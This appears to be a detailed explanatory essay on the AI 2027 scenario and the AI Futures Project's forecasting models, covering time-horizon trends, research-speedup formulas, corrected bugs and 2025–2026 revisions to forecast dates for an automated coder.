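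Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because in AI 2027 research feedback speeds up only the software half of progress. The overall speed is then 0.5 + 0.5 × the uplift to software research output. Feedback alone still leaves the lag unchanged, because the speed depends only on the capability reached as long as outside inputs are constant. However, a slowdown in compute now matters most if it comes before AI is contributing much. Halving the compute part cuts the speed from 1 to 0.75 when AI gives no help, but only from 5.5 to 5.25 when the uplift is 10.

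Some inputs that seem to come from outside depend partly on AI progress. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. That extra compute is then partly a result of better AI, so it belongs in s(y). Chips that a company buys with revenue from its latest model belong there too. If the model is late, these purchases are late by the same number of months, so they don't make the lag grow. Only the part of the budget that would change on a fixed date regardless of AI progress can make it grow.

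### One-off setbacks, slower rates and wrong beliefs about feedback

The formula with a(early) and a(late) applies to a one-off setback, after which the world returns to the scenario's rules. It does not apply to a persistently slower rate. If outside inputs are constant but supply only 65% of what the scenario assumed, every stage takes 1 ÷ 0.65 times as long, with or without feedback, and the stretching formula is exact. If the inputs' effect instead doubled every two years in both the scenario and reality, but was always 65% as large in reality, the end-of-2027 stage would be about 10 months late, rather than the 18 months the stretching formula gives.

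The two methods give very different dates when applied to the score of 0.17 for uplift to software research output. The stretching formula moves events predicted for the end of 2027 to the middle of 2041. If the same data instead mean that uplift started eight or nine months late and then grew at the expected rate, those events move only to about September 2028.

Lags can also build up steadily when no input has fallen short. Several commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* discussed how this can happen when a forecaster gives each step in a long chain its most likely duration, since a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. Say a step most likely takes three months, but has a one-in-four chance of taking two and a one-in-four chance of taking seven, for an average of 3.75. Ten such steps would take 30 months in the scenario but 37.5 on average, so an observer would measure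 progress at 0.8 times the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* did not simply pick the likeliest event each time, but to the extent that the problem remained, the lag would keep growing through 2027, and adding a fixed number of months to the later dates would not be enough.

A wrong belief about feedback is harder to detect early, because feedback contributes so little in the early chapters. Suppose that AI adds only half as much to software research output as the scenario assumed at each stage. In early 2026, the uplift would be 1.25 instead of 1.5, and the overall speed would be 1.125 instead of 1.25. That is 10% slower, which would put progress about three weeks behind after six months. By August 2027 in the scenario, the uplift would be 13 instead of 25. Overall progress would then be 46% slower, so each step would take nearly twice as long.

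*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warned that in this situation, small changes in how fast things accelerate can make dramatic differences to when they happen. The AI 2027 team's forecasts have moved in both directions for this reason. In December 2025, their new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, in significant part because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their view had moved towards the fourth case in the invented example.

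Of the data that can help to tell these explanations apart, the pace over separate periods is the easiest to collect. An average from April 2025 mixes an early setback with whatever came later. Measured separately, the pace returns to 1 after a one-off setback but stays below 1 in every period if progress is persistently slower. The authors' two gradings imply a pace of nearly 0.9 for 2026 alone, though part of the improvement came from a change in the predictions they graded.

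The later dates depend a good deal on the pace assumed from here on. At an average of 0.75 times the scenario's pace, the world was about four months behind in mid-August 2026, with almost 21 months of the scenario left before the end of 2027. It would reach that point in May 2028 if it matched the scenario's pace from then on, in July 2028 at 0.9 times that pace, and in December 2028 at 0.75. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, for other reasons.

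One cannot tell from the pace alone whether feedback is strong, because the same pace can come from large outside inputs and weak feedback or from small outside inputs and strong feedback. One also needs separate records of training compute, experiment compute, and staff. These inputs were central to the debate over Anthropic in November 2026. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had found no sign that faster growth in training compute explained much of this. Tadepalli objected that METR had not ruled out experiment compute. A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend, with everything else fixed, would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If the effects multiply, such a doubling would leave a factor of about 1.6 for AI and other causes to explain.

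Asking researchers what they would trade for better AI may measure feedback better than asking how much faster they feel. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI rather than the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculated that this corresponds to each researcher working about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is with an older AI rather than none, so the full effect of AI should be larger.

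Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought split the feedback loop into three links that can be checked separately. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to add to total research effort despite limited compute, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if progress has sped up, at least one of these links must be stronger than expected, unless inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. In the notation above, a faster dy/dt means a larger s(y) or a larger a(t). The second link is the least tested. Progress at twice the old rate is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more compute, but it doesn't show whether compute would cap progress at several times today's speed.

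The records that would distinguish these causes are mostly private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

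## How did the original model turn early progress into a coder date?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project used two simulations to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the growth of AI time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would match the best people on a research benchmark, then added time for everything the benchmark left out. The effect of a slow start on the coder date depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. The group replaced both simulations in December 2025.

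The simulations supported the scenario's 2027 date but probably did not produce it. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post explaining the method, jokes that the team chose the name "AI 2027" because its forecasts peaked in that year. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. His account fits better with the date's origin in Kokotajlo's earlier median.

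### Extending the time-horizon trend

Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, and Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tests. They each chose their own values for the uncertain parameters. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
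| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that later doublings take the same time / less / more | 45% / 45% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5 times normal (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times normal (2 to 20) |

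The required horizons are measured in working time, with a year counted as 2,000 hours. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. But METR's tests give clearer feedback than real work, and the people timed for the human baseline often didn't know the code. On METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times longer to resolve problems than people who knew the code. Lifland therefore raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. Jurkovic thought that even a one-month horizon would let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little human help.

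The 4.5-month doubling time was a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since the start of 2024, with some weight on an even faster trend in SWE-bench Verified. The choice matters because METR's slower trend reaches a one-month horizon in 2030 and its faster one in 2027, according to *Beyond The Last Horizon*.

Starting from 15 minutes, it takes ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and a little over 16 to reach Lifland's. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 and 73 months. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the totals fall to 29 and 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years on the constant trend but only about eight months on the accelerating one.

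### Starting from a benchmark and adding gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other simulation, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks, by averaging 1.5 on five of them without costing more than a human would. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human could score about 1.5 with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

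The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5, the score they counted as saturation, in 2026. To fit it, they had to guess the highest possible score, and they chose about 2. With a ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never have reached saturation. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist who published a long critique of the model in June 2025, objected to this guess and to the way the forecasters then adjusted the result by judgment. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

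In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the guess and the adjustments. But it largely accepted titotal's complaint that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and attributed the problem to a lack of time.

After saturation, the simulation adds the time needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and the real job. The forecasting company FutureSearch also supplied estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

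| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company's work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
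| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These sums show where the forecasters disagreed, but they are not the simulation's forecasts, because it draws each gap from a wide distribution. FutureSearch expected AI to manage month-long tasks soonest, but it expected a much later superhuman coder because it thought the work beyond those tasks would be harder.

FutureSearch's forecasters disagreed with Lifland most about how well AI would work without feedback. In RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about 3.4 times an hour. The forecasters doubted that AI would soon plan as well as humans where such checks were unavailable. They added that an AI in a real company would have to remember and weigh the changing, often unstated wishes of dozens of people. It might also have to understand a million lines of code to make the right change in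 a large codebase, and they thought generating training data for such work could be very hard.

Lifland expected that an AI capable of month-long projects would already have most of the skills needed for vaguer work, but admitted having repeatedly overestimated how much benchmark progress would matter in practice. In data Jurkovic cited, the best AI results on METR's "messier" tasks lagged those on the tidier tasks by 15 months for tasks of under an hour and by seven months for longer tasks, though success rates on the longer tasks were only about 10%. This is weak support for a three-month gap, and FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months looks at least as reasonable.

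### Speedups from partly automated research

Both simulations first counted how many months of progress at the 2024 rate remained. They then shortened the calendar time, because AI would be speeding up research before it could do all the coding. Only the algorithmic half of progress speeds up, so

overall speed = (m + 1) ÷ 2

where m is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to normal. With Lifland's medians, m rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. If f is the fraction of the remaining progress already made, the published code used

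m = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^f

Halfway along, the formula gives 3.06. When titotal applied it to earlier years, it gave values below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down. Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates did not show such a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project agreed that this was a bug. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed to grow exponentially:

m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^f

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. Completing 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, roughly the median requirement in the time-horizon simulation, takes about 31 calendar months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one. When the AI Futures Project reran the full simulation with the corrected formula, the median coder date moved nine months later.

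### What the forecasters got out of it

| Forecast for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon simulation, April 2025 | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
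| Time-horizon simulation, May 2025 | February 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |

The overall judgments account for factors outside the simulations, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland thought these factors were more likely to delay the superhuman coder than to speed it up.

Lifland revised both simulations in May after criticism from a reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change concerned diminishing returns. Researchers now had to double the total effort ever spent on algorithms for each further improvement of the same size, so extra AI labour produced less progress. This delayed the medians by 13 months in the time-horizon simulation and eight in the other. Lifland also made acceleration more likely at longer horizons. Only a quarter of runs now accelerated from the start, and most of the rest began accelerating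 later.

With the December correction also included, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon simulation was November 2029, 27 months later than the original. The probability of having one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Almost all of this change came from repairs to the equations, before the calculation included any real-world lag.

### What one lost doubling costs

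If AI's time horizon today is half what a forecaster expected, AI needs one extra doubling to reach the superhuman coder level, such as eleven instead of ten. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the coder arrives 4.5 months later than forecast, before counting any research speedups.

On the accelerating curve, if the next doubling takes T months and each one after it takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

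T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, ten doublings take 29.3 months and eleven take 30.9. The lost doubling adds only 1.6 months because the forecaster again assumes that the next doubling will take 4.5 months, so the additional doubling comes at the end, when doublings are quick. For Lifland's more distant threshold, it would add less than a month.

The same formula explains why the curve reaches infinity. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ (1 − d), here 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time because each takes up a tenth of whatever remains. Written as a function of the months t since the start,

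time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^−6.6

At t = 45 the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. The research speedups bring that date forward. An infinite 80% horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks, no matter how long the tasks take people. The simulation stops following the curve at the coder's threshold, before the horizon becomes infinite.

titotal pointed out that the starting horizon does not appear in T ÷ (1 − d), and described a test in which a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast still peaked in mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. With the median parameters, the accelerating curve then reaches a ten-year horizon in 45 months instead of 37, while the constant trend takes nearly 20 years instead of six. So the accelerating runs hardly moved and kept the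 peak in place, and the others moved far enough to drag the median with them. The simulation as a whole was sensitive to the starting horizon, but nearly half of its runs were not.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is. This shifts the whole curve later. In the 15-nanosecond test, the delay is about 160 years. If AI is only one doubling behind, it takes 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5 months to get from half the expected horizon to the full one, and then follows the original curve five months late.

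This is the better way to treat a lag, and it agrees with the general result that feedback tied to capability leaves a delay unchanged. But the published code did not make the adjustment automatically. A forecaster who entered a disappointing new time horizon and left the other settings alone would have concluded that it hardly mattered. In the runs of the May version where acceleration starts later, losing a doubling before it starts delays the coder date by the full 4.5 months.

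### Whether the curve should accelerate at all

titotal's main complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had given 40% to 45% of the probability to a very particular curve with little to justify it. One of their arguments was simply wrong. They had suggested that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it was a further sign of acceleration. A model that waited seven months for release was really seven months older than it looks on the graph, so if newer models wait only a month, the true climb took longer. They withdrew the argument.

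The AI Futures Project had also cited the faster doubling since 2024. titotal replied that the speedup might be temporary or a new constant rate, and that many different curves fit the same few points. The project agreed that the data could not settle the question, and said its case rested on two other arguments.

The more formal argument, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI gets there with a finite amount of effective compute, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The other argument is that people complete long projects by planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and they use these skills repeatedly within a project. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to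 2,000-year tasks mostly requires a little more of the same general skill.

Both arguments concern long tasks, and neither shows that doublings should already have been getting 10% shorter at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland tried to estimate the rate by judging how hard various jumps would be, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin only at horizons of weeks to months, and conceded that the simple formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

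Even so, Lifland has become more confident that acceleration will come, giving it a 90% probability on AXRP while calling the shape of the curve very hard to set. Lifland also said one sign to look for is that AIs' success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, as they get better at long projects. That did not seem to be happening yet.

### The misdrawn graph

The graph that accompanied AI 2027 made it harder to test the forecast against early results. It was meant to show a simplified curve on which each doubling of the time horizon was 15% faster than the last, whereas the simulation used 10%. Because of a coding error, the 15% applied to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025 but was about right at the start of 2027.

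Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new models landing near this curve as early, weak support for the forecast, but titotal objected that the curve did not come from the model. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error but argued that it had understated its own case. The simulation's central path to a March 2027 coder was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked more impressive against it. That is a fair answer about the speed of progress, but, as the group acknowledged, the results were much better evidence of how fast horizons were doubling than of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

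### Which early results could have moved the date

The doubling time affected the coder date by far the most. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about 5.3 months if measured from 1 April, the start date in the simulations. (The AI Futures Project's reply gives four months, but it counts 3.2 months between dates that are 4.2 months apart.) By early December the group had raised its median estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

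Lengthening the doubling time from 4.5 to 5.75 months adds about 20 months to Lifland's path on the constant trend and ten on the accelerating one, before accounting for research speedups. Losing a single doubling would cause only a small fraction of that delay. But there were too few models to estimate the doubling time precisely, and at the end of 2025 time horizons were still keeping up with the simulation's central curve for a superhuman coder in March 2027.

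The low early estimates of how much AI helped researchers mattered much less. In the corrected formula, halving the initial contribution, so that m starts at 1.05 instead of 1.1, adds less than three months to the 39-month example. A delay in saturating RE-Bench would have delayed the benchmarks-and-gaps date by almost as many months. Revenue and company valuations were not inputs. The missed SWE-bench target could matter only indirectly, through the doubling time.

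Results from 2025 could not resolve the largest uncertainties. They could not show whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one month or 1,200 years on METR's tests, and Lifland and Jurkovic noted that benchmarks able to check their gap estimates did not yet exist. Even if time horizons had grown exactly on schedule, that would not have refuted FutureSearch's dissent. The most useful early evidence on it would have been whether AI was improving as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

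The model that replaced these simulations drops RE-Bench and combines the two methods. It projects when the time horizon will reach a required length, then optionally adds a gap. It keeps the accelerating curve, with a median d of 0.92.

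## Why did the coder forecast move by years when the lag was only months?

At the end of 2025, when events were about three months behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Slow results in 2025 account for only about seven months of that delay. Most of the rest came from new equations, in which AI gives researchers much less help before it can do all the coding. Over the next eight months, the forecasters moved their dates earlier by two years or more, although events were still behind the scenario.

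### From computing power to an automated coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced the new model, which simulates the leading AI company. Its outside inputs are projections of the company's computing power and research staff. The company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training new AIs, running experiments and running AI coders. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which make training more efficient. Multiplying training compute by this efficiency gives effective compute, the model's main measure of the AI's capability. A company with four times the training compute and algorithms five times as efficient has 20 times the effective compute.

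The automated coder (AC) arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. Nobody knows that level, so in December 2025 the forecasters estimated it from time horizons. They ran the simulation with only human researchers to estimate how fast effective compute had been growing, and compared this growth with the trend in METR's time horizon measurements. This gave them an expected time horizon for each level of effective compute. They then guessed what horizon an AC would need and extended the trend to find the level of effective compute that matched it.

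Suppose, for example, that effective compute grows tenfold a year while the time horizon doubles every six months. Each tenfold increase then buys two doublings, and an AC that is ten doublings away needs 100,000 times today's effective compute. If the horizon doubles every five months instead, each tenfold increase buys 2.4 doublings, and the AC needs only about 15,000 times as much. How long the company takes to get there is a separate calculation. Slower growth in computing power delays it, and help from AI brings it forward. (The real model also makes each doubling somewhat easier than the last.)

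Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project explained in the comments that the model uses time horizons only to set this requirement, which is difficult to do. Kokotajlo assumed that an AC would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and Lifland assumed about 130 years. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought even three years was "complete overkill", because a shortage of good experiments would hold research back well before AIs reached that horizon.

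### What partial automation is worth

In the model, coding consists of many tasks, some much harder to automate than others. As effective compute grows, the share AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and human coders move to the rest. Since a project needs all of its parts, the remaining human work limits how fast the whole project can go.

Kwa's summary of the equations makes it possible to see how strong this effect is. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks so fast that they never hold anyone up, the company's total coding labour rises by a factor of

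(1 − f)^−1.5

The model then takes roughly the square root, because a hundred coders working in parallel achieve far less than one coder working a hundred times as fast. Finally, it combines coding with the computing power available for experiments, which AI coders don't increase. The table follows these steps, giving coding and experiment compute equal weight for illustration.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Total coding labour | After losses from working in parallel | Output of experiments |
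|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |

On these assumptions, a company that has automated nine tenths of its coding gets little more than twice as much out of its experiments. The right weights are very uncertain. Lifland's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour was 2 to about 200 times.

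More experiments don't speed up progress in proportion for long, because ideas get harder to find. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

S is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose β = 1 and the company's efficiency and research effort both double every year. If AI suddenly and permanently doubles the company's research effort, progress is twice as fast at first. But the company soon reaches harder ideas, and growth gradually returns to the old rate. Its algorithms end up only twice as efficient as they would have been, which is a lead of one year. Under the original AI 2027 model, the same help would have permanently doubled the growth rate, and the company would have gained another year's lead every year.

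### Where the five years came from

With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon simulation gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if doublings get faster, or September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031. The authors split the larger difference, about five years, into four parts.

Weaker help from AI before the superhuman coder (SC) added about two years to the forecast. Some of this was the diminishing returns just described. The rest came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up software research on the way to the SC. The bug in the old formula accounts for half of the change in those estimates, and the forecasters' optimistic choice of curve for the other half.

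Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old simulation had left out. Including it also makes AI coders less useful in the simulation, so about three of the five years came from a lower estimate of what partial automation can do. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a fourth year.

The final year of the shift came from updated parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend. This was the only step that used results from 2025. Because 80% time horizons had risen more slowly than the old median parameters implied, the SC date moved 0.6 years later, or about seven months. That is more than the three-month lag because the slower rate also applies to all future doublings. The 0.6-year figure may be too high, since it ignores the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. The February grading, which put 80% time horizons on schedule,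 had compared them with a different curve.

So the large shift was mainly a correction to the old model. Its dates were too early under the assumptions its authors now preferred, and would have been even if 2025 had gone exactly as the scenario described. Lifland had already made part of the correction in May 2025, but the five-year comparison starts from the version before those changes.

The forecasters' own estimates moved less than their model's. Lifland's median for the SC was already 2030 in April 2025, because he suspected mistakes in the old simulations. In December, his parameters gave an AC in late 2030, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for further mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's estimate went from 2028 for the SC to 2030 for the AC. His parameters gave 2029, and he added a year out of caution. He had an intuitive sense that an AC was less than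 five years away, but decided that his intuitions were probably wrong.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had begun to change their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) months before the new model was ready, and the AI Futures Project recorded their reasons. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 because of the corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, after seeing early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

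Greenblatt's reasoning at the time suggests how ordinary progress can delay a forecast. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting a leap in 2025, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 or the long-run average of 210, but without a leap. A forecaster who had put some probability on a leap should then expect AGI later, even though progress had sped up.

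### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower bar

The December forecasts depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo reported that if doublings never got easier, his model's date for an AC moved from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also kept doubling every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, found that changing only how much easier each doubling gets could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

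Kwa built a model with eight parameters instead of 33 to see how much the extra complexity mattered. It leaves out time horizons, accelerating trends and full automation. AI does a growing share of research and development but never all of it, and the remaining human work limits the speed. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. This covers all AI research rather than just coding, so it isn't directly comparable with the AC forecasts. But cautious assumptions can still give a date in the early 2030s without the most disputed parameter.

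In December, Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. He attributed the fast growth since 2024 to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from trial and error. They couldn't keep doing this once it took up most of their training compute. He also wrote that he would expect an AC sooner if the trends continued at their current pace or if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026.

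On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had given slightly later starting points, 2030 and mid-2032.) METR had released a new version of its tests, which showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

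A rough calculation shows about how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% time horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last.

| Required horizon | Current doubling time | Time until the horizon reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 45 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 41 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 30 months |

The total saving is 15 months, close to the actual change in Kokotajlo's median. About three quarters of the saving comes from the faster doubling. Cutting the requirement by two thirds saves less time because it removes only the last one or two doublings, which are the quickest.

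METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 supported the faster trend, but one result this uncertain can't establish a new doubling time. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that within two months the estimate had risen from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Taken literally, that is more than one doubling in two and a half months. But METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

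Other evidence also suggested that the improvement was real. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs completing very large software projects with only moderately sophisticated tools, provided that the results were easy to check, though large projects of this kind are also where one would expect AI to do best. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

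### August 2026: measuring uplift and revenue instead

By August, the team had found two other ways to set the effective compute an AC needs. One was a trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, which Kokotajlo had wished for in December. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined it with revenue and time horizons, and its three authors all gave uplift the most weight. The uplift that would accompany an AC is easier to estimate than the time horizon, and an uplift-based forecast depends less on whether the trend accelerates. However, uplift is harder to measure.

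The simple version of the method assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no gain at all. The waiting time is then

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a coding uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026. The table changes one number at a time.

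| Assumption | Months to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Coding uplift today is 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Coding uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Coding uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| AC needs a coding uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |

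Halving today's gain, from 1 to 0.5, adds exactly one doubling time to the wait. A slower doubling time lengthens the whole wait, so going from 5 months to 7 makes it 40% longer. Overestimating the present uplift therefore makes a forecast too early by a few months, while overestimating its growth may make it too early by much more. The exception is when the uplift is very close to 1, because small differences there amount to several doublings.

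Kokotajlo treated a coding uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It came from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all research labour, which suggests a higher number for coding alone.

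The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The gain above the baseline of 1 therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later survey, was well ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the gain was growing more slowly.

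Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would not change the doubling time. If they always report twice the true gain, the true gain still grew twelvefold. The trend would look too fast only if the bias grew over time. A bigger concern is that the surveys covered different people. The 2025 figure is the median answer of some of Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean from a later survey. These differences could make the growth look larger or smaller than it was.

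One reader objected to turning an uplift into a date for an AC at all, because a company might still need human coders however much faster AI makes them. If AI can't do one essential task, AI alone produces nothing. This is a fair criticism of the simple formula. The full model deals with it by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task at some finite level of capability, so its S-shaped curve levels off at 105% of tasks rather than 100%. Kwa had called that number "somewhat arbitrary". The authors reply that a curve levelling off at exactly 100% would leave humans better at some important coding tasks forever, which they consider unrealistic. That is a good reason to expect full automation eventually, but it doesn't determine how long the last tasks will take.

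The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon, and used a current rate of five to seven times a year. If an AC would arrive when the leading company earned $1 trillion a year, getting there from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026 would take 14 months at tenfold annual growth and 18 months at sixfold. The $1 trillion threshold is invented for this example, and any real threshold is a guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

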